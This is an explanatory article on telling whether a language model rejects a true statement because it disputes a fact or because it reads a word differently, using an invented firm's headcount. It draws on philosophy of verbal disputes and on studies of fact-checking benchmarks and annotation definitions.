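# Telling whether a language model rejects a statement because it disputes the fact or because it misreads the words

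## Two reasons a language model may call a true statement false

People and programs often ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to judge whether a sentence is true, usually supplying a passage of evidence. The model answers true or false and briefly gives its reasons. Sometimes it calls a true sentence false. The usual explanation is that the model lacks a piece of knowledge or has garbled the evidence. But it can also have all the facts right and take a word in a different sense from the one the writer intended. Philosophers call a disagreement over the use of a word verbal or metalinguistic, as when two people who know the same facts about tomatoes disagree over whether to call them fruits or vegetables. *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements* (Allen and Groth, 2025) applied this idea to language models that check database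 entries, where researchers had typically attributed such errors to mistakes about the facts.

### An invented firm

Everything that follows uses one invented example. A passage about a firm reads, "At the end of 2024 the firm had 430 people on its payroll and 95 agency workers." A staffing agency pays the agency workers and sends them to work at the firm. A model reads the passage and answers "false" to this statement: "The firm employed more than 500 people at the end of 2024." The statement is true, because its source counts agency workers as employed, which makes the total 430 + 95 = 525.

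The model may have assigned the 95 agency workers to the wrong year, say 2023, leaving only 430 people at the end of 2024, fewer than 500. It would have counted the agency workers if it had placed them in the right year. This is a factual disagreement because the model and the source use "employed" in the same sense but differ about when the agency workers were at the firm.

The model may instead have the year and both numbers right but not count agency workers as people the firm employs, because the agency employs them. The total is again 430. This disagreement is about meaning because, roughly, it would end once both sides agreed on how to use "employed". Saying that a model "takes" a word in some way means that its answers follow the pattern they would if the word had that meaning.

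| | When were the 95 there? | Does "employed" cover them? | Total, end of 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | End of 2024 | Yes | 525 | True |
| Model with the wrong year | Another year | Yes | 430 | False |
| Model with another meaning | End of 2024 | No | 430 | False |

Asking the model how many people the firm employed would not settle the matter, because the answer is 430 either way.

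Official bodies sometimes leave agency workers out of a firm's headcount. Eurostat's *Persons employed* (2021), the definition that the EU's statistical office uses for business statistics, excludes workers supplied by other enterprises. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, tells organisations to include agency workers on their own payroll and exclude those on the agency's. The European Commission's guide to which firms qualify as small or medium-sized does count people seconded to the firm if national law treats them as employees, and these can include temporary staff. Article 7 of the EU law on agency work, in the chapter *Employment and Working Conditions*, counts agency workers at the agency towards the threshold for setting up bodies that represent workers, but it lets a member state count them instead at the firm that uses them, as though that firm employed them directly.

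So the model that gets 430 by leaving out agency workers may have used an acceptable reading of "employed" that a competent official could share. That reading is a misreading if the source, or an accompanying definition, rules it out.

### One score, two repairs

The common way to grade a model is by accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match an answer key. If v_i is the model's verdict on statement i and r_i is the answer in the key, then over N statements

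accuracy = (number of statements with v_i = r_i) / N.

The firm records this sum as the same pair, verdict "false" and key "true", however the model got to 430. No statistic computed only from such pairs can show whether the model used a wrong year or gave the words a different meaning.

The two reasons call for different fixes, though. If the model has put the 95 in the wrong year, a clearer passage or a correction in the prompt may give it the right one. Telling it that "employed" includes agency workers would change nothing, because it already counts them. A model that leaves agency workers out needs that definition, or a statement that reads "employed, agency workers included", and repeating the date would not help. Allen and Groth draw the same distinction for databases. Correcting the database or giving the model the right facts can resolve a factual disagreement, while a disagreement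 about meaning may require defining terms in the prompt or revising the database's vocabulary.

Both causes occur in practice. *CREATE* (2026) tests how well models find connections between people, films, drugs and the like. The researchers used the model gpt-oss-120b to judge whether statements were true, and checked its judgments against their own labels for 346 of them. The model accepted only 77% of the 274 true statements, rejecting about 63. Only 52% of the statements it called false were false. The researchers name two main sources of error, which the 77% figure does not separate. One is a gap in knowledge about obscure people and things. For example, the model found no verifiable record of a musician named Rick McPhail, so it rejected a statement linking him to the German musician Thees Uhlmann. The other is that the model often misinterprets the relation in a statement or the things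 that the relation connects.

Allen and Groth tried to count the cases of each. They gave nine models 250 entries from Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia, each with a related Wikipedia passage. The models each rejected between 10.4% and 50.4% of the entries. GPT-4o, one of the nine, then read the reasons for each rejection, including its own, and found a dispute about meaning in 219 of the 554 rejections, or about 40%. One model rejected the entry that chocolate is made from sugar. It acknowledged that makers add sugar to produce sweet chocolate, but said that sugar is not a primary ingredient. Its objection concerned the meaning of "made from" more than any fact about chocolate. No human checked GPT-4o's classification, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 40% figure is better evidence that such rejections happen than of how often they happen with current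 models.

### How a model produces a verdict and its reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software picks one. When a model judges a statement, the verdict is the part of its response that gives the label, such as "false", and the rationale is the part that gives reasons.

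A model can give its rationale before or after its verdict. Only a rationale that comes first can influence the verdict, because the model then produces the verdict with those reasons already in view. The order does not always affect accuracy much. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested both orders on real-world claims. The small model LLaMA 3.1 8B got 72.5% right with the reasons first and 69.7% with the verdict first, while another small model, Qwen3-8B, did slightly better with the verdict first. The order matters more to anyone who wants to know why the model answered as it did.

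A model's verdict and rationale do not always agree. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) includes a case in which GPT-5-mini, set to minimal reasoning effort, accepted a grader's assessment in its verdict but argued for rejecting it in its rationale. A rationale is therefore evidence of why a model reached its verdict, but it can mislead.

The software often picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Sampling repeated answers means giving the model the same prompt many times and counting the verdicts, for example nine "false" and one "true". A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature zero the software should always choose the most likely token, but verdicts can still change. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models grade other models' answers ten times at temperature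 zero on one cloud platform. On the benchmarks where the grading model had to pick the better of two answers, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending mostly on which model was grading.

The number of repeats needed depends on the model and the question. In a similar task, Yagubyan (2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*) asked two small and now dated OpenAI models each question 50 times. On average, it took 11 answers to have a 95% chance that their majority matched the majority of all 50, and 15 for the questions the models answered least consistently.

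Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows whether its answer is stable, but not whether it is right. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested models on 84 false claims that misrepresented real scientific studies. Given the full study and detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 returned the same verdict on every claim in all three runs, yet it labelled only 44.6% of the claims incorrect. Those errors were failures to reject false statements, whereas this section concerns rejections of true ones, but a model can repeat either kind of error consistently. The verdict on the invented firm could be such an error, whether the model disputed the fact or misread the words. Ten answers of "false" out of ten would rule out a chance slip but would not distinguish between those two explanations.

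### What makes a rejection wrongful

In studies of accuracy, the reference standard is the answer key, the set of labels against which researchers score the model. The labels may come from experts, a database or the document that contains the statement. A wrongful rejection, which statisticians call a false negative, is a verdict of "false" on a statement that is true by that standard.

The qualification "by that standard" matters because the standard itself can be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI that looks for disease around the roots of teeth, mentions a label with a sensitivity of 0.27, meaning that it picked up only about a quarter of the diseased cases found by examining the tissue. If a model scored against that label detected some of the other cases, those correct answers would be counted as errors.

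A standard can also be right under one definition and wrong under another. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared four of the written definitions of protest available to political scientists. One excludes events where the protesters are violent and another includes them, so the correct label for a sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows depends on the researcher's definition. Halterman and Keith do not regard any of the four as more accurate than the rest; each suits a different purpose. Similarly, for the invented firm, a verdict that leaves out the agency workers is wrong under the source's definition but correct under Eurostat's.

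A term's definition states a condition, and its extension is the set of things that meet that condition. The extension of "people the firm employed at the end of 2024" has 525 members under the source's definition and 430 under Eurostat's. A model with the wrong year uses the source's definition but gets the wrong set because it is mistaken about who was there. If a model leaves out agency workers, it gets the wrong set because it started from a different definition.

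Different definitions can also cover the same cases. If a firm has no agency workers, it doesn't matter whether "employed" includes them, so a model could judge a thousand such firms correctly without revealing which definition it uses. Even when a firm has agency workers, the definitions give different answers only if counting those workers takes the total past the number in the statement. If the invented firm had 510 people on its payroll, the statement would be true under either definition. A high accuracy score is therefore weak evidence that the model and the source use a word in the same sense.

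### Where models give such verdicts

A fact-checking model commonly retrieves documents and then decides whether they support a claim, refute it or leave it open, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes. Models also help clean databases by answering yes or no to each entry. For *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), two models checked entries against a textbook, and researchers kept the 6,157 that both approved and discarded 1,843. When a model reads contracts and other legal texts, the question may be only about meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes the experiments of the American judge Kevin Newsom, who used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping". In social science, models label texts according to a written definition. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues found in *Measuring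 Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) that three recent models changed more labels, on average, when the definition's meaning changed than when only its wording did.

To find out which of the two explanations holds for a given rejection, an investigator first needs a precise criterion for telling disagreements about words from disagreements about facts, and then has to fix what the statement, the question and the verdict options mean. The next steps are to read the model's stated reasons, reword the statement and remove the disputed term, supply a definition and ask again, and check whether the model applies that definition. The investigator then combines the results, including those for the invented firm, into a diagnosis and measures how often such diagnoses are right. The last two topics are the use of a model's reasons to justify an automated verdict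 and the limits of what the tests can establish.

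## When a disagreement is about words and when it is about facts

As a rough criterion, a disagreement about meaning would end once both sides agreed on what a word means. The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a definition and a test in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He was writing about arguments between people, but the disagreement is much the same when a source counts a statement as true and a model calls it false.

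### The man and the squirrel

Chalmers begins with a case that William James published in 1907. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks around the tree, and the squirrel moves as he does, so the trunk is always between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing from the north of the squirrel to its east, south, west and north again, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it, to its left and in front again. James wrote that once this distinction is made, "there is no occasion for any farther dispute."

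The sentence that started this verbal dispute could also start a factual one, if the parties agreed that the man went round some animal but one of them thought it was a mouse. Likewise, one model may reject the statement "The firm employed more than 500 people at the end of 2024" because it disputes the fact, and another because it misreads the words, so a tester has to diagnose each rejection separately.

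On one common account, a dispute over a sentence is verbal if the two parties' definitions make it equivalent to two different sentences, and the parties agree about whether each of those is true. The invented firm example fits this account. For the source, the statement means "Payroll staff and agency workers together came to more than 500." For the model that leaves out agency workers, it means "Payroll staff alone came to more than 500." Both sides accept the first of these sentences and reject the second.

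Chalmers considers this a useful sign of a verbal dispute but too narrow as a definition, because people use many words that they cannot define. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael disagrees with Linnaeus and insists that the whale is a fish. The two could agree about the whale's lungs, warm blood and outward shape, and differ only over whether appearance or biology should decide what counts as a "fish", without either having a clear definition of the word. Likewise, a model may never count agency workers as employed and yet, when asked to define "employed", give an answer that doesn't settle whether they count.

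Another account defines verbal disputes by the proposition a sentence expresses, meaning what someone who utters it asserts to be the case. A dispute over a sentence S is verbal if S expresses one proposition, p, for the party who accepts it and another, q, for the party who denies it, while both agree that p is true and q is false. Chalmers tests this account with a variant of James's example that he calls the deferential squirrel. Suppose both people mean by "go round" whatever their community means by it, and the community uses only one of James's two senses. One person then asserts the same proposition that the other denies, so one of them is wrong and the account no longer counts the dispute as verbal. Yet they agree about every step the man and the squirrel took, and learning what "go round" means would still end the argument.

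Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, quotes a more everyday example from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American says that more than seven billion people live on earth. A German who speaks English replies that there are far fewer, because he thinks "billion" means a million million, as *Billion* does in German. Because he intends to speak ordinary English, he denies exactly what the American asserts, even though they do not disagree about the size of the population.

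The same thing could happen with the firm. Suppose the prompt tells the model to use every term as the source does but omits the source's definitions. If the model then excludes the agency workers, it has arguably denied the source's proposition. A tester who relied on the propositions account would look for a factual error and correct a year that the model already had right.

### A definition and a test

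Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence S verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression T in S, and their dispute over S arises wholly in virtue of that disagreement. "In virtue of" means a kind of explanation stronger than causation. If two people quarrelled over the meaning of a word, came to dislike each other, and then began contradicting each other about politics, their disagreement about the word would have caused the political dispute. The political dispute still wouldn't be verbal.

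Here, a word's meaning is distinct from its extension, the set of things it covers. Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson killed his ex-wife will also disagree about who is a murderer, but they can mean the same thing by "murderer". Similarly, the model with the wrong year can disagree with us about who is employed while meaning the same thing by "employed".

A dispute over a sentence S is verbal if the parties, being reasonable, would agree on whether S is true once they agreed on the meaning of a term T in it. In the lecture slides *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers contrasts "Pluto is a planet" with "Oswald killed Kennedy". People who agree on what "planet" means will agree on the first sentence, but people who agree on what "killed" means may still disagree on the second.

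The test gives the expected results for the firm. Agreeing on what "employed" means would change the verdict of the model that leaves out agency workers, but not the verdict of the model that has the wrong year.

The test also avoids a difficulty in Chalmers's definition, which works best if everyone who uses a word has beliefs, perhaps unspoken ones, about what it means. Cohnitz doubts that everyone does. Young children use words competently before they can think about words. And the German in the example presumably believes that "seven billion people" means seven billion people, which is correct but doesn't reveal his mistake. Cohnitz prefers to treat meaning as a matter of how a speaker is disposed to classify real and imagined cases. A tester can check those dispositions in a model without deciding whether the model has beliefs about English.

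Chalmers calls the test a rough guide and lists exceptions. For example, if settling the meaning of "killed" made one party more obliging, that party might then give way about Oswald too, and a factual dispute would be mistaken for a verbal one. This is a practical worry with language models, since a model may change its answer merely because a new prompt suggests that the old one was wrong.

The phrase "if reasonable" also causes a problem. Suppose a model has the right year and shares the source's meaning but adds 430 and 95 and gets 485. A reasonable judge who shared that meaning would accept the statement, so the test, read literally, counts this arithmetic error as a disagreement about meaning. The definition does not, because the model and the source never differed over a word. A tester therefore needs some independent sign of a difference over a word before applying the test.

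A third exception, which Chalmers credits to Timothy Williamson, concerns logic. Some logicians deny that every sentence of the form "P or not P" is true, arguably because they understand "not" differently from their opponents. If each side accepts that "not" could have the other's meaning, the dispute looks verbal. If they disagree about which meanings are possible, it is much less clear that the dispute is verbal. This problem seldom arises with words like "employed" and "protest".

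### Mixed cases

Many disputes have more than one cause. Chalmers calls a dispute wholly verbal if it arises entirely from a disagreement about meaning, and partly verbal if a disagreement about the facts also contributes. For example, a model might leave agency workers out of its count and also put them in the wrong year. Teaching it the source's meaning would not change its answer, because it would still place the 95 agency workers in the wrong year. Correcting only the year would not change its answer either, because it would still leave them out.

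Two smaller errors can also lead a model to reject a statement when neither would do so alone. Suppose the passage adds that 15 of the 95 agency workers were trainees. A model that doesn't count trainees as employed and misreads the payroll figure as 415 gets 415 + 80 = 495. Correcting either error alone brings the total to 510 and changes the verdict to "true".

| The model's error | Total and verdict | After correcting the meaning only | After correcting the facts only | After correcting both |
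|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | 430, false | 430, false | 525, true | 525, true |
| Leaves out agency workers | 430, false | 525, true | 430, false | 525, true |
| Both of the above | 430, false | 430, false | 430, false | 525, true |
| Leaves out 15 trainees and misreads 430 as 415 | 495, false | 510, true | 510, true | 525, true |

A tester who corrected only the meaning would attribute the trainee case to meaning alone and miss the misread figure. The same tester would attribute the case in which both errors are larger to the facts. Also correcting the facts, in a separate test, reveals both mistakes.

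A difference in meaning can also produce agreement. Chalmers calls this merely verbal agreement. Suppose the passage mentions 80 freelancers, whom the source does not count as employed. A model that puts the agency workers in the wrong year but counts the freelancers gets 430 + 80 = 510 and answers "true". This matches the key only because the model used a different meaning of "employed". With the source's meaning, it would have got 430. An accuracy score counts the answer as correct, and a study that examines only rejections would miss it.

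### Misreadings, other readings and arguments over what a word should mean

Once a tester knows that a rejection depends on the meaning of a word, the tester still has to ask whether the model misunderstood the word. The German speaker did misunderstand "billion", which has one current meaning in English. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, built a well-known thought experiment on this kind of mistake. A patient has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He then tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the claim and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

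Burge next imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to ailments outside the joints. His use of the word is standard there. Because only the community differs, Burge concludes that what the man thinks when he uses the word depends partly on the people around him.

Whether the patient in Burge's example misuses "arthritis" depends on how his community uses the word, so examining him alone can't reveal it. Likewise, an investigator who wants to know whether a model has misread "employed" has to check the source and its definitions. If these don't settle the matter, a reading that leaves out agency workers is admissible, because Eurostat also leaves them out. This makes "employed" harder to judge than "arthritis", since it has several standard definitions in use at once, while the patient's word had only one, which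 any dictionary contained.

A model's readiness to give way is weak evidence that it misread the words. The patient dropped his claim when the doctor corrected him, but a competent statistician would also switch definitions on request, without having misread anything. Whether the model misread a word or chose another acceptable definition, the disagreement is about meaning and may disappear when the prompt includes the source's definition. Only a misreading counts against the model; if its reading was acceptable, the statement should be written more clearly.

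People may also know how someone else uses a word and object to that use. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute, often unspoken, about how best to use a word, which the parties conduct by using the word in competing ways. They distinguish it from factual disputes about usage. If a visitor asks what counts as tall in a country and two locals disagree about whether Feynman, standing in plain view, is tall, the locals may have different information about local usage. Two cooks who have tasted the same chili and disagree about whether it is "spicy" are negotiating where the threshold should be, since none is settled. They care about the result because a cook will probably stop adding spice once the chili counts as spicy. A radio debate over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on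 a list of the century's greatest athletes was similar, since everyone knew what the horse had won.

Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. That would limit what the idea explains about ethics, but the chili and the racehorse would still be examples of people who agree on the facts and continue to dispute a word.

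A model's rationale can take the same form. It might include the fact that the source counts agency workers as employed, along with an objection that no firm should describe them that way because readers will assume the firm pays them. Supplying the source's definition would not help, since the rationale already accounts for it. The prompt would need an instruction to judge the statement by that definition, whether or not it is a good one.

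### Whether anyone can separate meaning from belief

All of this assumes that an investigator can determine how a model interprets a word separately from what it treats as fact. Two well-known arguments from twentieth-century philosophy suggest that this is harder than it seems.

The truth of a sentence depends on both language and the world. As Quine (1951) might have put it in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if Brutus had stayed at home, and it would also be false if "killed" meant "begat". Two people can therefore disagree about whether an utterance is true only if they disagree about the world or about what the utterance means. Eelink (2014) places this remark of Davidson's at the start of his thesis, *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic*.

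Davidson (1974) points out in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that if we know only that someone holds a sentence true, we know neither what he means by it nor what he believes. His attitude to the sentence is "the vector of two forces", meaning and belief. The same holds for a sentence he rejects. In the case of the firm, the model may or may not count agency workers as "employed", and may or may not treat them as working there at the end of 2024. Three of these four combinations lead to "false", so a single rejection rules out only the one in which the model matches the source on both points.

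Quine goes further and argues that it makes no sense to divide the truth of an individual statement into a linguistic part and a factual part. Science as a whole depends on language and experience, but we test our statements against experience together, and when something doesn't fit, we can choose which of them to revise. Davidson similarly argues that when other people think differently from us, neither a general rule nor any evidence can settle whether they hold different beliefs or use different concepts. If this is right, a tester who says that a model misread "employed" has chosen one of several descriptions that fit the evidence.

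This argument is right about a single verdict, so a tester shouldn't diagnose a rejection from the verdict alone. But Davidson also shows how people judge whether a disagreement is about words or facts. You watch a ketch sail by, and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are both two-masted boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast, the jigger. Your companion may have mistaken one for the other. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he sees the jigger's position correctly and uses "yawl" differently from you. These judgments, which Davidson says we make all the time, draw on much more than the one sentence.

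A model's other answers can help us choose between the two explanations, as the companion's eyesight and clear view do in the earlier example. Suppose the model also accepts the statement "At the end of 2024 the firm had 95 agency workers." The simplest explanation is that it has the year right and leaves agency workers out of "employed". A critic could reply that this answer also depends on meaning, and that the model may take "2024" to mean 2023. But then it would read the date that way in the passage and the original statement too, so all 525 people would be at the firm on the same date and the model should have accepted the original statement. To keep the wrong-year explanation, the critic has to suppose that the model reads the same word differently from one sentence to the next.

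Testing more cases makes it easier to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. Plunkett and Sundell treat a speaker's pattern of use as important evidence of meaning. If one person never calls an animal an "athlete", even when he knows all the facts about it, and another person does, that is some reason to think they mean different things by the word. Suppose a model judges statements about twenty firms and rejects exactly those that are true only if agency workers are counted. One difference in meaning explains all the rejections, whereas errors about dates would have to occur separately for each firm, and always where counting agency workers changes the answer. The pattern is still not conclusive, because the model might be relying on a false generalisation, such as that agency workers always leave before the end of the year. Only a question about that would expose it.

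Choosing the simpler explanation is part of what philosophers call charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that interpreters start out knowing neither what a speaker means nor what the speaker believes, which leaves them with too many unknowns. They solve the problem by assuming that the speaker is broadly consistent and mostly believes what they would believe in the speaker's position. Davidson considers this assumption necessary, because nobody could begin to interpret a stranger's words without assuming a good deal of agreement.

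Careless use of the principle of charity would turn every wrongful rejection into a disagreement about meaning, because an odd enough reading can make almost any answer correct. Davidson guards against this by leaving room for "explicable error", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an interpreter should attribute a false belief to a speaker when that is the more reasonable explanation. If the passage about the firm mentions both 2023 and 2024 in one long sentence, a mix-up over the year is an ordinary mistake that we can explain without assuming the model uses "employed" in an unusual sense.

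Testers also have a great advantage over the interpreter Davidson describes, who cannot assume that the speaker shares his language. A model trained on huge amounts of English text answers most questions about "firm", "payroll" and "2024" as other users of English would, so the meaning of only one word is in doubt.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine and Davidson both held that different interpretations of a speaker can fit all the evidence equally well. Quine concluded that in such cases there is no fact of the matter about what the speaker means. Davidson compared the rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. He thought meaning was the structure that the successful interpretations share.

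Sentences closely tied to the meaning of the disputed word are hard for a tester to classify. Suppose a model writes, "The agency, not the firm, is the employer of these workers." This could be a belief about contracts, which the source shares, or part of what the model takes "employed" to mean. Further questions may show which it is, for instance questions about agency workers who have contracts with both the agency and the firm. If they don't, and both descriptions predict the same answers to every question and every correction, then choosing between them has no effect on the repair, and an honest diagnosis is "undetermined".

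### If models have no beliefs

Some readers will object to saying that a model believes or means anything, and philosophers disagree about whether it can. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, programs built around a language model that store what functions as their beliefs and desires in plain English. It argues that many philosophical accounts of belief imply that such agents can have beliefs. It also reports that, on the view that a belief must play a role like the one psychology finds in human minds, language agents may not qualify because they work very differently inside. The argument applies less easily to a model that judges a single statement and then stops, because such a model is simpler than a language agent.

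*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model's different outputs are predictable from a single underlying state resembling a belief. Its results support describing models this way as a useful abstraction. The paper leaves the philosophical dispute open, acknowledging that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models believe anything.

The distinction between words and facts can be defined by the model's answers alone, so it does not depend on who is right. A wrongful rejection is a disagreement about meaning, in this behavioural sense, if it meets three conditions. First, the model usually accepts the statement when the prompt adds the source's definition without changing the evidence. Second, it usually still rejects the statement when the prompt makes the facts unmistakable but leaves the word undefined. Third, its answers about other cases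 follow the pattern that a different definition would produce. In a factual disagreement, clearer facts change the verdict, the definition does not, and the model's other answers fit the source's use of the word. These two kinds of disagreement correspond to the first two rows of the table above, and the other two rows are mixtures.

This version needs controls because it cannot distinguish a model that understands a definition from one that merely changes its answer when given new text, the side effect Chalmers warned about. It also drops Cohnitz's condition that, in a dispute between people, at least one party must believe he can't agree with what the other has said. That condition makes no difference to someone deciding whether to rewrite a passage or add a definition.

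### Causes that are neither

A model may also call a true statement false without holding a different belief about the facts or interpreting the words differently.

The model may lack evidence. If a search program retrieved the sentence about the payroll but missed the one about agency workers, the model has no basis for counting 525 people. "Not enough information" would be the right answer, if the prompt offers it. A model that answers "false" instead has treated missing evidence as evidence against the statement, much as gpt-oss-120b did when it rejected a statement about a musician it found no record of. In a test that only corrects facts, this case looks like a factual disagreement, because supplying the missing sentence changes the verdict. Asking the model how many agency workers there were can reveal the difference, because a model without the evidence should have no figure to give.

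A model may also make a mistake in reasoning. It can have the right year and figures and understand the source, but add 430 and 95 and get 485, or get 525 and then write the wrong label. A definition or a clearer passage doesn't address this kind of mistake, although a second attempt or a calculator may help. Some of these mistakes are random and disappear when the tester repeats the question, but a model can make others every time.

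The answer key may also be wrong. Suppose its figure of 95 agency workers came from the firm's June report, and only 40 remained in December. The firm then employed 470 people in December by the source's own definition, and the model was right to answer "false". Clarifying the meaning of "employed" will not change the model's answer, and a prompt that changes the facts to match the key will pass the key's error on to the model. When a model still rejects a statement after a tester has supplied both the definition and the evidence, the answer key is worth rechecking before the model.

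## Fixing what the statement, the question and the verdict options mean

A tester can't call a verdict a misreading until someone has written down the intended reading. For the invented firm, that means recording that "employed" includes agency workers, and where that definition comes from, before looking at any verdict. A tester who chooses the definition afterwards can always find one that makes the model look right or wrong.

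After writing down what a word means, the tester has to leave that definition out of the first prompt to learn how the model interprets the word without an explanation, and add it only in a later test. If the source doesn't define the word, the tester should list each admissible reading with the verdict that follows from it, such as "true" if agency workers count and "false" if they don't.

The tester also needs to specify what the question and the verdict options mean. A model can have the facts right, interpret every word of the statement as the source does, and still answer "false" because it interprets "false" or the question differently from the tester.

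### The words of the statement

Halterman and Keith sort definitions into three levels of detail. The least detailed is the bare label, as when a researcher asks "Is this a protest?" without defining the word. A dictionary entry, such as "a public (often organized) manifestation of dissent", has more detail but has to cover every use of the word. The most detailed is a stipulative definition, which an expert writes for a particular purpose. ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence and protest, for example, defines a protest as an in-person public demonstration by at least three people who are not violent themselves, though others may be violent towards them.

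Halterman and Keith compared four definitions of protest, including ACLED's. The other three come from ACE, a programme for extracting information from text automatically; CAMEO, a scheme used for several machine-coded datasets of political events; and the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States.

| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
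| Smallest size | "A large number" of people | Three people | One person, by implication | No limit |
| Violent protesters | Count | Don't count | Count, in a subclass for riots | Count |
| Labour strikes | Count | Don't count without a demonstration | Count, in a subclass | Not recorded, for lack of resources |
| Online protests | Probably don't count | Don't count | Not addressed | Count |
| Hunger strikes | Not addressed | Don't count | Count, in a subclass | Not addressed |

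Suppose 300 dockworkers go on strike without demonstrating, and a model must judge the statement "There was a protest at the port." The statement is true under CAMEO's definition and false under ACLED's. The Consortium leaves strikes out of its data to save work, so their absence is poor evidence of what it means by "protest."

Halterman and Keith trace every labelling error to one of two causes. A conceptualization error comes from an incomplete definition, which can lead even a perfect annotator to the wrong label. An operationalization error occurs when an annotator, human or machine, misapplies the definition. They limit this account to tasks in which a complete definition would determine the right label for every text.

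This division differs from the one between words and facts. If the prompt doesn't define "employed" and the model leaves out the agency workers, that is a conceptualization error, which the prompt's writer can fix. If the prompt includes the source's definition and the model still leaves them out, that is an operationalization error. Putting the 95 workers in the wrong year is also an operationalization error, though it has nothing to do with the meaning of "employed".

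Researchers who relied on human annotators found gaps in their definitions early, because the annotators asked questions such as "Do labor strikes count?" A model given only the label usually returns a plausible answer rather than a question. Halterman and Keith call this silent failure and include their own earlier work as an example. They had used a model to find reports of police failing to intervene in communal violence in India, but had not defined what counted as intervening.

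A more accurate model can't make up for an incomplete definition, and Halterman and Keith ran a simulation to show why. In it, a researcher wants to know how peaceful protests affect some outcome, such as the vote against a government. Each run had 10,000 invented documents. About 14% reported a peaceful protest, which raised the outcome by 1, and 5% reported a violent event, which lowered it by 5. A complete codebook (the written instructions for labelling) excluded violent events from "protest". An incomplete one didn't mention violence, so annotators counted the violent events too.

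In Halterman and Keith's simulation, experts labelled 1,000 documents exactly as their codebook required. A model labelled all 10,000 from the same codebook, making random mistakes at a rate that Halterman and Keith varied. A published statistical method then used the experts' labels to correct for the model's mistakes. Over 250 runs with the complete codebook, the estimates centred on the true effect of 1 and clustered more tightly as the model made fewer mistakes. With the incomplete codebook, the estimates were still wrong even as the model's error rate approached zero.

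The settings of the simulation show how wrong. Documents labelled "protest" under the incomplete codebook make up 19.45% of the total, of which 14.45 points are peaceful protests and 5 are violent events. Their average effect is

(14.45 × 1 + 5 × (−5)) / 19.45 ≈ −0.54.

The researcher would conclude that protests lower the outcome, even though peaceful protests raise it. The statistical correction can't fix this error, because the experts worked from the same incomplete codebook as the model. Halterman and Keith chose these effects for their simulation, and a gap in a definition does less damage when the cases it wrongly lets in have little effect on the outcome. But the simulation shows that a model can match an answer key perfectly and still repeat an omission made by the people who wrote the key.

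Halterman and Keith propose that a definition should cover every feature that experts in the field consider relevant, and that two experts working separately from the text alone should give nearly identical labels. In the firm example, a tester could give two colleagues the passage, the statement and the written reading. If one gets 525 and the other 430, the reading needs more work. The people who make the answer key need the same definition as the model. But models tend to handle long prompts less well, so it makes sense to define only the words that could change the verdict.

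Many published test statements are not this clear. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) drew examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and used a model to discard statements too vague to check, about 42% of the pool. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" is. That left 1,749 examples. People closely examined 344 of them in which at least one of four models had contradicted the answer key and given reasons that three other models, acting as judges, all approved. They classified 159 as ambiguous, or 9.1% of the 1,749, and another 117 as mislabelled.

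Language was the main problem in about 30% of the ambiguous examples, for instance when a key term had several meanings. Numerical precision was the main problem in another 10%, as when a document had 1000.3 and the statement had 1000. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved one small specialised model, MiniCheck, from second place to fifth. The share of ambiguous examples could be higher than 9.1%, because nobody checked the examples where the models agreed with the answer key.

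### The verdict options

Fact-checkers often use labels between "true" and "false", but they don't agree on which ones. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) describes "mostly true" and "half true" as ambiguous, especially for a claim with several parts, and notes that a claim can be accurate but misleading.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) had five leading models judge 1,000 recent claims that users had sent to the fact-checking platform Lenz. The models had to choose "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" or "False", and the prompt did not define these options. On 67% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the majority or there was no majority. On 34%, two models were at least two steps apart on the scale, and on 21%, one model answered "True" and another "False".

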